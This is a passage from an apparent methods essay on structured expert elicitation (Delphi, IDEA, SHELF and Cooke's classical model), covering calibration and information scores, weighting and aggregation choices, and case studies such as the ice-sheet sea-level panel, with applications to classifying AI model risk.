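Replies followed in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt, in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?*, agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that Sackman had confused the technique with its bad applications. Sackman's text is open to this objection, since he concedes that he had not surveyed the applications comprehensively and that the unreliability of most results was "suggested, but not proven". Joseph Coates, in *In Defense of Delphi*, called Delphi a method of last resort for problems that no adequate model covers. He thought its value lay in making participants confront the complexity of an issue and question their own assumptions, not in producing highly reliable figures.

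Coates's defence is fair for a planning exercise but concedes too much for risk classification, because a regulator who uses a panel's probability to decide which safeguards a company needs is relying on the figure itself. Sackman's demand for outside checks is right here. The experiments that Rowe and Wright collected meet it only in part, because their questions had answers that somebody could look up or wait for. More experiments on football scores will not show whether a panel that does well on them also does well on bioweapons.

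### Letting the panel talk

Written feedback is slow and easy to misread. If two experts differ because one assumes that novices can ask the model to check their work and the other doesn't, a two-minute conversation will reveal it, while three rounds of questionnaires may not. Several protocols therefore put a discussion between two private estimates. An early one is the nominal group technique, also called estimate-talk-estimate. Rowe and Wright (2001) list six studies that compared it with Delphi. The nominal group technique did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and the other three showed no notable difference. They suspect that discussion can give too much influence to the most vocal or eloquent members, which would cancel some of the benefit.

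The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) belongs to this family. The experts first investigate the question and give private estimates in the four-step format (lowest, highest, best guess, confidence). The organiser then shows the group everyone's estimates under codenames, and a facilitator leads a discussion in person, by phone or by email. The facilitator asks what evidence could explain the high and low answers, and whether everyone has understood the question the same way. The discussion is explicitly not meant to produce agreement. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, weighting them equally or by performance.

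In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers could later be checked. In a remote exercise, they randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 future events or measurements there. A group's combined judgement was almost always better than those of its individual members, and the second round improved both individual and group judgements. The researchers attribute this improvement partly to the discussion, which cleared up ambiguous wording.

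That is encouraging, since the participants were estimating real quantities in the field and not facts from an almanac. But the improvement was measured by comparing the same people's first and second answers, so some of it could come from simply thinking twice, as some people in Rowe and Wright's experiment did when they answered again without feedback.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, goes further towards a common answer. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield, and EFSA's guidance includes the Sheffield method as one of three protocols, alongside Delphi and Cooke's. The experts again begin with private judgements, usually a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's numbers and shows all the curves together, and the experts discuss why they differ. The facilitator then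 asks the group to agree on one distribution instead of collecting a second set of private estimates. The agreed distribution should be the one that a rational impartial observer would hold after seeing the judgements and hearing the discussion.

The imaginary observer lets experts agree without pretending to share a view. If one expert believes that about 5 novices will finish and another believes that about 40 will, neither can sincerely adopt the other's view. But both may accept that an outsider who had listened to them would put most of the probability on low numbers and keep a substantial chance of a high one. The facilitator proposes a probability curve, states what it implies (for instance, a 15% chance that more than 30 people finish) and adjusts it until the group finds the implications reasonable.

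IDEA would instead average the same two experts' distributions by a fixed rule, so anyone with the numbers could repeat the calculation. A SHELF distribution can reflect the quality of an argument, which an equal-weight average can't. But a different facilitator might have ended up with a different curve, and the final step takes place in open discussion, where seniority and eloquence influence the result. The private first judgements at least remain on record, so a reviewer can see how far the group moved.

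Few studies have tested SHELF directly. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation Using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Cameron Williams, Kevin Wilson and Nina Wilson (2021) scored several ways of combining experts' judgements for a clinical trial. SHELF, Cooke's method and equal weights all beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but one trial isn't enough to rank the three reliably.

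AI risk researchers have tried something close to IDEA, which they call a modified Delphi. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had nine security experts estimate how AI would change one type of cyberattack. The experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion of the contentious points in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about the probability that a step would succeed, partly because probabilities are capped at 100% and damage estimates are not. Their estimates also varied more when the questions described AI systems capable of harder tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, and see the benefit of the exercise as helping experts pinpoint where they disagree.

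For a panel of company staff and outsiders, the private second estimate seems safer. A company biologist can explain an unpublished result in the discussion and the others can question it, then everyone can revise their estimates without having to disagree in public.

### What counts as consensus

Many Delphi studies ask experts to rate statements, such as "developers should publish their full test set-up", rather than estimate probabilities. They then report which statements reached consensus, which depends as much on the organiser's rule for what counts as consensus as on the experts' ratings.

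*Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a Delphi study on how to report statistical studies of the scientific literature, used a nine-point scale. It included an item if 80% of the answers fell between 7 and 9, and excluded it if 80% fell between 1 and 3. The organisers noted that 75% is the common figure. An item that 78% of a panel rated 7 or higher would reach consensus in many published studies but not in this one. Neither threshold is wrong, but an organiser who picks one after seeing the answers can decide which items pass.

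Smaller choices also matter. GLOBAL's organisers treated any item that reached consensus in the first round as final. Khan and Prithula's *PSI-Delphi*, which uses language models as simulated panellists, keeps every item open and always holds a second evaluation, because equal scores may hide different reasoning. A consensus rule for ratings may also make no sense for probabilities. The 272-expert MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), set a strict rule for its five-point scales, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within a point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. It reported whole distributions for questions with continuous answers.

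Who is on the panel matters as much as the percentage. A Delphi on AI evaluation practices in 2026 surveyed 121 participants from four groups over two rounds. It was preregistered, meaning the organisers recorded their plan before collecting answers. Industry and regulators differed on checks that someone outside the company can verify.

With a split like that, a single consensus rule can give different results depending on who is on the panel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the industry participants and 95% of everyone else support a certain check. If a panel of 120 has 40 people from industry, 96 of the 120 support the check, which is exactly 80% and counts as a consensus under GLOBAL's threshold. If 60 of the 120 come from industry, support drops to 87, or 72.5%, and the same check fails under either threshold, even though nobody has changed their mind. Preregistration prevents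 the organiser from adjusting the rule afterwards, but it doesn't control the mix of people, so the results for each group have to appear next to the total.

The disagreement over outside checks matters because a panel that estimates an AI model's risk from published test scores mostly has to trust whoever ran the test, often the developer. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published test results for AI models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time.

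Some organisers deliberately look for disagreement among experts. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Policy Delphi, a variant for policy questions, with European policymakers, researchers and staff of non-governmental organisations to bring out perceived tensions in the development of AI governance. For a regulator deciding whose evidence to accept, a table showing that companies and inspectors disagree about outside checks may be more useful than a list of statements everyone agrees with.

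## Cooke's classical model: scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's classical model includes the outside check that Sackman found missing from most Delphi studies. An analyst scores each expert on the seed questions, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the target questions into one distribution. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats "this expert's probabilities are right" as a hypothesis and calculates how well the true answers to the seed questions fit it.

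### Seed questions and four bins

The model only makes sense if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call this one of its main assumptions. They prefer seed questions that ask experts to predict something in the same field that an official report will reveal within weeks. Little-known past data from the field or predictions from a neighbouring field are reasonable substitutes, and past data from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Good seed questions are scarce for a technology with little track record.

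A seed question should test whether an expert can give a sensible range for a quantity she isn't expected to know exactly, such as, for a food scientist, the number of Salmonella outbreaks a confidential report counted in one Dutch province. Cooke first recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when the experts have a full day and no more than 35 target questions.

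For every question, seed or target, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three numbers cut the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert's probabilities are right, true answers should fall into the bins with probabilities

> p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The method assumes continuous quantities, so it handles small counts poorly. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who thinks that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. The expert's 5% quantile has to be lower than one, and the only lower count is zero, which implies a one in 20 chance that a negative number of reefs will become diseased. A question about ten novices in a laboratory would have the same problem, and a question about a hundred would be safer.

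### The calibration score

Once the true answers are in, the analyst counts how many fell into each of an expert's bins and divides by N, the number of seeds. This gives the observed shares, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between the observed shares and the expected ones is

> I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin adds nothing. Statisticians call this quantity relative information, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart.

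Even a perfectly calibrated expert will usually show some gap, because a handful of true answers rarely falls exactly as expected. The analyst needs to know how large a gap luck could produce. If the expert's probabilities are right, the seeds are independent of each other and N is large, then 2N × I(s, p) follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging mismatches of this kind. The calibration score is

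> C = the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p)

C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through luck alone. A score near 1 means that the record fits the expert's stated probabilities, and a score near 0 means that luck alone would rarely produce so large a mismatch.

Two invented experts, A and B, each answer ten seeds:

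| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | I(s, p) | 2N × I | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For A, the two outer bins add 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.1386 to the gap, and the two inner bins add 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.0942, for a total of 0.0444. For B, the same sum is 1.0751 − 0.3244 = 0.7507.

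A's ranges missed two of the ten true answers, while 90% ranges should miss one on average. A still gets 0.83, which is the highest possible score on ten seeds because the number of answers in each interval must be whole and cannot match the expected 0.5 or 4.5. B's ranges missed six, which would almost never happen to a well-calibrated expert.

The analyst scores the whole set of answers together because adding up separate scores can hide an expert's errors. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, imagines an expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. If the analyst scored each toss separately and added up the results, the expert would get the same total whether the coin came up heads 50 times or 100 times. The analyst can see that 50% was badly wrong in the second case only by looking at all the tosses together.

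### The information score

An expert could avoid nearly all misses by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures how concentrated each expert's answers are compared with a uniform distribution over an interval called the intrinsic range.

To find the intrinsic range for a question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest quantiles that anyone on the panel gave, extends this range to include the true answer if the question is a seed, and usually adds 10% of the width at each end. If the lowest quantile is 10, the highest is 60 and the true answer lies between them, the intrinsic range runs from 5 to 65. For percentages, the analyst can use 0 to 100. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin, which adds as little information as possible to what the expert said.

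Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of the intrinsic range that the expert's four bins cover. The information score for the question is the same kind of gap as before, now between p and r:

> information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Suppose experts estimate how many of 100 novices will finish a set of laboratory tasks, with an intrinsic range from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 gets an information score of zero, because a uniform distribution over that range has the same quantiles. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. This agrees with Cooke's rule of thumb that doubling the score roughly means halving the distance between the outer quantiles.

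The score also depends on how the expert spreads probability within the range. Hanea and Nane point out that answers of 15, 17 and 75 also earn about 1.15, even though the range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. It depends on the other experts' answers, because one extreme answer widens the intrinsic range and makes everyone else's distributions look more concentrated. Analysts therefore cannot compare information scores across studies, though they can compare calibration scores after adjusting for the number of seed questions.

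### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores and sets the product to zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff:

> combined score = C × information if C is at or above the cutoff, and 0 otherwise

Each expert's weight is that person's combined score divided by the panel's total.

Suppose that A's information score is 1 and B's is 2. A's combined score is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83, and B's is 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036. A gets 99.6% of the weight without a cutoff, and any cutoff above 0.002 gives A all of it. To match A's weight, B would need an information score about 460 times A's. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores vary by several powers of ten. He designed the model this way so that experts cannot make up for poor calibration by sounding sure of themselves.

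These are global weights, which stay the same for every question. The analyst can instead use item weights, which replace the expert's average information score with their score on each question. A virologist who gives a narrow range for a question about cell cultures and a very wide one for a question about shipping would then get more weight on the first question than on the second. This helps only if experts recognize when they know little about a question, and Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that it works better after more training in giving probabilities.

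The theory behind the model requires a cutoff above zero but does not specify its value. Some analysts choose a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01. Others set it so low that every expert keeps some weight, or use the seed questions to choose it. To do the latter, they pool all the experts, score the pooled distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, drop the expert with the lowest calibration score, and repeat until one expert is left. They then use the pool with the highest score.

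This optimised pool typically gives weight to only one or two experts. Cooke defends this on the grounds that those experts usually cover the views of the rest, and that the experts with no weight still help to set the intrinsic range. That may satisfy a statistician, but a regulator would still have to explain to 18 eminent scientists, and to anyone who dislikes the result, why the final figure came from two of their colleagues. An analyst who wants to give weight to more experts should say so, and fix the cutoff before seeing the scores.

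The last step is to average the experts' distributions, using the weights. Averaging their quantiles is easier, but the result can be badly overconfident. Suppose two experts with equal weight answer the question about 100 novices, one with 5, 15 and 25, and the other with 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the quantiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, which implies a 90% chance that the number lies between 22.5 and 42.5. The first expert gives that interval a 12% chance and the second gives it 13%. Averaging the distributions keeps both humps, one around 15 and one around 50, so the decision-maker can see that the experts disagree.

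### Honest answers pay in the long run

Experts who want more influence might try to misstate their beliefs. A scoring method is strictly proper if an expert can maximize her expected score only by stating her real beliefs. The combined score has this property only asymptotically, as the number of seed questions grows without limit.

If an expert's stated quantiles differ from her beliefs, she should expect the observed shares to converge to something other than p as the number of seed questions, N, grows. I(s, p) then converges to a number above zero, so 2N·I(s, p) grows without limit and her calibration score eventually falls below any cutoff above zero. The cutoff matters because the information score has no upper bound, so without one an expert could in principle offset a very poor calibration score with extremely narrow ranges. The proof also assumes that the expert regards the seeds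 as independent.

Ten seed questions are too few to approximate the long run, so an expert who recognises them can game her calibration score. She could deliberately get two of them wrong, one far too high and one far too low, and make her other eight ranges so wide that they cannot miss. If her medians are sound, she will score above 0.7 about 71% of the time. A perfectly calibrated expert who answers honestly will score that high only about 7% of the time, mostly because her ranges seldom miss exactly once at each end.

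The wide ranges would lower the cheat's information score, so she might not gain weight overall, and a reviewer who saw her answers would notice the two silly ones. Still, the theorem's guarantee of honesty is weaker in practice than it sounds. Mixing seed questions in with the target questions helps a little, but Hanea and Nane concede that experts will recognise some seeds about the past.

### A test statistic, not a measure of knowledge

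With ten seeds, a well-calibrated expert should average half an answer in each outer bin. Cooke notes that the usual rule of thumb for this kind of test is at least five expected observations per bin, which statisticians often relax to one. Hanea and Nane simulated ten seeds and found that the true distribution of 2N × I is quite far from the chi-square curve. Cooke says that ten seeds can identify only large differences between experts.

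Moderate overconfidence therefore goes undetected. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time, with the misses split evenly between the two ends, will most likely get 1, 4, 4, 1 on ten seeds, the pattern with the highest possible score. The same shares over 100 seeds would lower her score to 0.03, but organisers cannot ask busy people 100 seed questions.

Cooke defends the compromise by arguing that large differences between experts are common. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. A coarse test is enough to identify the minority who do much better.

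The calibration score is a poor tool for ranking that minority. Hanea and Nane invent two experts who give identical answers to ten seed questions, except that four of one expert's medians are exactly right. Because of how the bins treat a true answer that equals the median, the expert with the four perfect estimates scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated and that nobody should read much into the difference. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so the less accurate expert would still get about twice the weight.

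The score also ignores how far a true value falls outside an expert's range, so a value just above the range counts the same as one a thousand times higher. An expert can also fail even if her ranges contain all ten true answers. If all ten lie between her medians and her 95% quantiles, she has consistently guessed somewhat low, and her calibration score is 0.001, worse than B's after six misses. Cooke would say this is correct, since ten answers on the same side of the median are very unlikely if the median is right. But an honest expert could also get this score if the seeds are all linked, for example if every answer depends on the skill of the same group of novices.

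A high calibration score means that an expert's stated uncertainty fitted the facts on these questions, not that the expert knows more about the subject than the others. Someone who knows little and says so can be perfectly calibrated. Only the information score, which affects the combined score less than calibration does, counts against that person.

### A real panel: ice sheets and the sea

Models of the great ice sheets are too unreliable to settle how much the ice will add to sea level, a problem that anyone classifying AI models would recognise. In 2018 a team that included Cooke put the question to 22 specialists. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

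The team chose active researchers, mainly based on their publications in the previous five years, and sought a balance of ages, genders and specialisms. Thirteen came to a two-day workshop in Washington and nine to another near London. Another nine were invited but did not come, five of them because they did not want to.

The experts gave quantiles for snow accumulation, ice flow into the sea and meltwater runoff in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, for warming of 2 °C and 5 °C and for four dates from 2050 to 2300. That made 72 quantities with three quantiles each, in addition to 16 seeds. One seed in a precursor study was the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre.

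The group discussed the target questions, and then everyone answered privately, which took six to eight hours. On the second day the team showed the experts preliminary results and invited them to revise their answers, but few did.

The team set aside the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions, which left 20 to score. Here are the eight who passed a cutoff of 0.01, with two of those who did not:

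| Expert | Calibration score | Information score on the seeds | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.399 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.147 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.090 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.090 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.090 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.036 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.00000001 | 1.99 | 0 |

Expert 3 had the best calibration score, but expert 14 gave narrower ranges and received slightly more weight. Expert 2 was among the most informative experts but had by far the worst calibration score.

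The optimised cutoff would have been 0.399, leaving only experts 3 and 14, both from the Washington workshop. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 to keep experts from both workshops, which lowered the combined score of the pooled distribution only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480.

For 5 °C of warming, the pooled distribution for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 has a median of 51 cm and a 95% quantile of 178 cm. For 2 °C, the figures are 26 cm and 81 cm. Including the other causes of sea-level rise raises the 95% quantile for 5 °C to 238 cm. Bamber and colleagues advise coastal planners to consider rises of more than two metres this century.

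The weights made little difference among the eight experts who passed. Before the team added a baseline of about 8 cm, the median for 5 °C in 2100 was 43 cm with performance weights and 46 cm with equal weights. The choice of whom to include mattered more. In a simpler calculation that treats the ice processes as independent, equal weights for all 20 experts give a median of 81 cm, and the optimised weights for the best two give 51 cm. That choice could affect how high a planner builds a sea wall, but the difference between the medians does not show that the weights improve the estimate.

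Experts with good calibration scores still disagreed. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the data and found that the two experts with the most weight differ almost twofold. For 5 °C of warming, expert 3 expects the ice sheets to add an average of 79 cm to sea level by 2100, and expert 14 expects 43 cm. Both did well on the seed questions, but these tested how they handle uncertainty in their field, so their scores don't show whose view of the ice is right.

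The experts also had to judge how the processes depend on one another. For example, they estimated how likely meltwater is to exceed its 95% quantile if ice flow in Greenland exceeds its own. This dependence matters most for the extreme outcomes that usually determine a risk class. Kurowicka and colleagues put the chance that the ice sheets add more than two metres by 2100 at 1% if the processes are independent, and at 4.8% with the dependence that the experts described. With the same quantiles, a rule that triggered precautions at 2% would therefore trigger them only if the experts had been asked about dependence.

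An ambiguity came to light only during the second workshop. The questionnaire asked about ice "discharge", which could mean the total volume of ice that flows out or only the smaller volume that raises sea level, since ice already below sea level displaces water. The team asked all 22 experts which they had meant. Four had given the total volume, and one of the four had a high calibration score and a large weight. The team corrected that expert's figures using an ice-sheet model. Under equal weights, one misreading among 20 experts would have had a limited effect, but performance weights concentrate influence in a few people, so their misunderstandings matter more. The seeds could not prevent this, because an expert can answer all 16 well and still misread a target question.

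## Does weighting experts by performance improve the result?

Nobody will know before 2100 whether the ice-sheet panel's two best-scoring experts or the equal-weighted average of all 20 came closer to the truth. Most target questions are similarly hard to check, so researchers have had to compare the two weighting methods on seed questions, whose answers are already known. They have disagreed since 2008 about how to do that fairly.

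### Scoring the weights on their own seeds

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, compiled data from 45 expert panels that had answered seed questions, on subjects from nuclear accidents to option trading. They pooled each panel's judgments once with performance weights and once with equal weights, then scored both pools on the seed questions. The performance-weighted pool had the better combined score in 44 of the 45 panels.

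But the same seed questions had set the weights, so beating the equal-weight average on them doesn't show that performance weighting will do better on new questions. Cooke and Goossens raised this problem themselves, and Clemen (2008) pursued it in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asking how well the method does on questions not used to set the weights.

### Holding some seeds back

Cross-validation can address Clemen's concern without waiting for the target quantities to become known. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seeds and scores both pools on the rest. Clemen left out one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and used the new pool to predict the missing answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights did better in 9 of his 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good,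 a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights on 28 panels, but not on 40.

Cooke argued that leaving out one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose a coin has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert had given heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so their records are equally good and each gets half the weight. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the other nine tosses make the first expert look four times as credible as the second. The pool then gives tails, the result it has to predict, only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head does the reverse, so the pool always gives the omitted result less than a 50% chance, although the weights from all ten tosses were sensible. The bias is real, but its size in practice is unclear because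 panels are never this symmetrical.

In 2014 Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every way of dividing the seeds into one group for setting the weights and another for testing them (1,022 ways for a panel with ten seeds). According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the 62 panels in that study. Many of those divisions leave only one or two seeds for setting the weights, too few to tell a good expert from a lucky one. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the seeds, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every way of choosing the 80%. Performance weights won in 26 of 33 panels run between 2006 and 2015. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

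On held-back seeds, the performance-weighted pool typically scored 1.4 times as high as the equal-weighted one, down from 3.4 times when the same seeds were used to set and test the weights. Results on held-back seeds ranged from 0.4 times for a panel on surgical procedures to 7.5 times for one on errors by flight crews. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels, including those 33. The performance-weighted pool scored higher in 42 of them and typically scored 1.6 times as high. Cooke is an author of both these tests of his own method, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculations.

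### Narrower ranges, worse calibration

Performance weights score better in these tests because they give narrower distributions. Across the 49 panels, their calibration score on held-back seed questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. In the 33 earlier panels, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights, so their ranges were roughly half as wide.

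The tests may make that trade look better than it is. A panel with ten seeds leaves only two for testing. If one of the two true answers falls outside the pool's 90% range, the pool still gets a calibration score of 0.19. Two answers are therefore a weak test of overconfidence, while a narrow range still earns its full information score. Colson and Cooke argue that a weak test affects both pools equally, but it favors whichever pool is more overconfident. When they held back half the seeds, which makes the test stricter, performance weights won in 22 of the 33 panels and the typical margin fell to 1.3 times. The margin may also have fallen because weights set on half the seeds are less reliable.

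### The random expert test

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested whether differences in experts' performance could be due to chance.

Marti and colleagues tested whether differences between experts are due only to luck. They made 1,000 shuffled versions of each of 44 panels. For a panel of ten, they randomly reassigned the ten answers to each seed question among ten made-up experts, so each made-up expert ended up with a mixture of answers from real people. If the real experts differ only by luck, the shuffled panels should look much like the real one. If they truly differ, shuffling spreads the bad answers around, and the average calibration score falls because a few misses are enough to push a score towards zero.

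In 16 of the 44 panels, the real panel's average calibration score beat more than 95% of its shuffled versions, compared with about two panels expected from luck alone. A panel on removing nitrogen from Chesapeake Bay beat 997 of its 1,000 shuffled versions. The result was weaker among the 17 panels that gave five quantiles instead of three. Their average scores still beat the shuffled versions more often than luck would predict, but their best experts' scores did not do so significantly. Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on their 49 panels and estimated that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of them.

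This is good evidence that experts' scores on one seed carry over to the others, but it doesn't show that the differences between experts reflect lasting skill. An expert who was tired, or who misunderstood what a 5% quantile is, would do badly on every seed that day, and the test would count that as a real difference. This may not matter for weighting, since the expert answered the target questions on the same day. But the test can't show that an expert who is good at judging quantities that others have measured will also be good at judging quantities that nobody has measured.

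The worst experts in the real panels differed more clearly from their counterparts in the shuffled panels than the best experts did. Seed questions therefore seem better at identifying poor judges of uncertainty than at ranking good ones. This supports using a low cutoff, such as the 0.01 that Bamber and colleagues chose for the ice sheets, more than giving all the weight to one or two experts.

### The case for a simple average

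With equal weights, the organiser doesn't need to find seed questions, choose a cutoff or explain to most of the panel why their answers didn't count. The equal-weighted average is also hard to beat on calibration. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, its score fell below 0.05 only once, whereas about three quarters of the 530 individual experts in the larger set scored below that level. If the experts' ranges are all too narrow but lie in different places, averaging them gives a wider range, which offsets some of the overconfidence.

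Performance weights can depend heavily on which seed questions the organiser chose. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for the 2018 ice-sheet panel with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 of its 16 seed questions, using the optimised cutoff. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to the full weight, depending on which three questions were left out. The researchers conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights, though a regulator has to act on one particular set.

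### Experts who share sources

Neither weighting method corrects for experts who rely on the same source. Suppose four of five experts rely on the same review article and estimate that 10 of 100 novices will finish a laboratory task. The fifth has run her own trial and estimates 40. The average of the five estimates is 16, but counting the review article only once gives 25. Any error in the article could also affect four of the five estimates. A panel assessing an AI model has the same problem if all its members have read the same company's test results.

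Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, tried to correct for overconfidence and for similarities between experts. In a Bayesian method, a decision-maker treats the experts' answers as evidence and uses them to update her own beliefs. Hartley and French's model groups experts who gave similar answers to the seed questions and widens the ranges of those who were overconfident on them. It then combines the judgements within each group, then across groups, so four experts in one group count for less than four who think independently.

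*Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (2021) applied the model to 14 experts who had estimated the effects of another eruption like Laki's in Iceland in 1783. On the seed questions, whose answers were known, the true answer had fallen outside an expert's 90% range 72 times out of 112, when about 11 would be expected. Cooke's model gave all the weight to three experts. The Bayesian model kept all 14, in three groups of four and two groups of one. The two models' medians were mostly close, but the Bayesian ranges were wider. For the largest number of fissures that might open, Cooke's model gave a 90% range of 6 to 98, and the Bayesian model gave −25 to 174. A negative number of fissures is impossible, so an analyst using the Bayesian model in practice would have to rule out negative values.

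Hartley and French cross-validated Cooke's model and a Bayesian model on 28 panels. The Bayesian model was better calibrated in 20 panels but less informative in 26. Cooke's model had the higher combined score for calibration and informativeness in about two thirds of 2,706 splits of the seed questions. Cooke's model is built to maximise this score, and Hartley and French call for research into whether the score favours performance weights.

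Grouping experts by their seed answers has a more basic problem. Experts may agree because they read the same article or because they are all right, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Hartley and French considered asking experts directly about shared sources, but they expect that experts often won't know why they agree.

### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

An organiser who uses equal weights still has to choose between averaging the experts' distributions and averaging their quantiles. Cooke's model averages distributions to avoid the overconfidence that averaging quantiles can produce, but Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler suggested in 2013 that averaging quantiles might be better.

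Suppose two experts each give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, one centred on 40 and the other on 60. Averaging the quantiles gives a bell curve centred on 50, with a 90% range from about 34 to 66. Averaging the distributions gives the same mean but a wider 90% range, from about 27 to 73. If each expert is well calibrated and has seen different evidence, the truth probably lies between them and the wider range is too cautious. If only one expert is right, the narrower range leaves out much of what that expert thinks likely.

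In practice, experts are seldom that well calibrated. Averaging quantiles gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, while averaging distributions did so in one.

The choice between averaging experts' medians and pooling their distributions also affects the best estimate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had 48 experts estimate how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The actual number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200 whether experts were weighted equally or by performance. A few very high answers can greatly raise an average of medians but have little effect on the median of a pooled distribution.

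Cooke and colleagues compared ways of combining experts' estimates on 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equal-weighted pool. Performance weights therefore cut the error by only about a tenth compared with equal weights, even though they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them. An organiser who needs only a best estimate gains more from collecting and averaging whole distributions than from weighting the experts.

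### When each method is better supported

Performance weights are better supported than equal weights when the panel has answered at least ten seed questions close to the target questions and at least one expert did well on them. In the 49 panels, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights on held-back seed questions if the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high if it wasn't. An analyst can also cross-validate the panel at hand. If performance weights score higher than equal weights on the seed questions used to set them but lower on held-back ones, Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights might be justified for that panel.

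Equal weights are safer when there are few seed questions or when they differ from the target questions. They also suit decisions where missing an extreme outcome would be worse than giving too wide a range. This is common in risk classification, though a wide range will sometimes put a harmless technology in a strict class.

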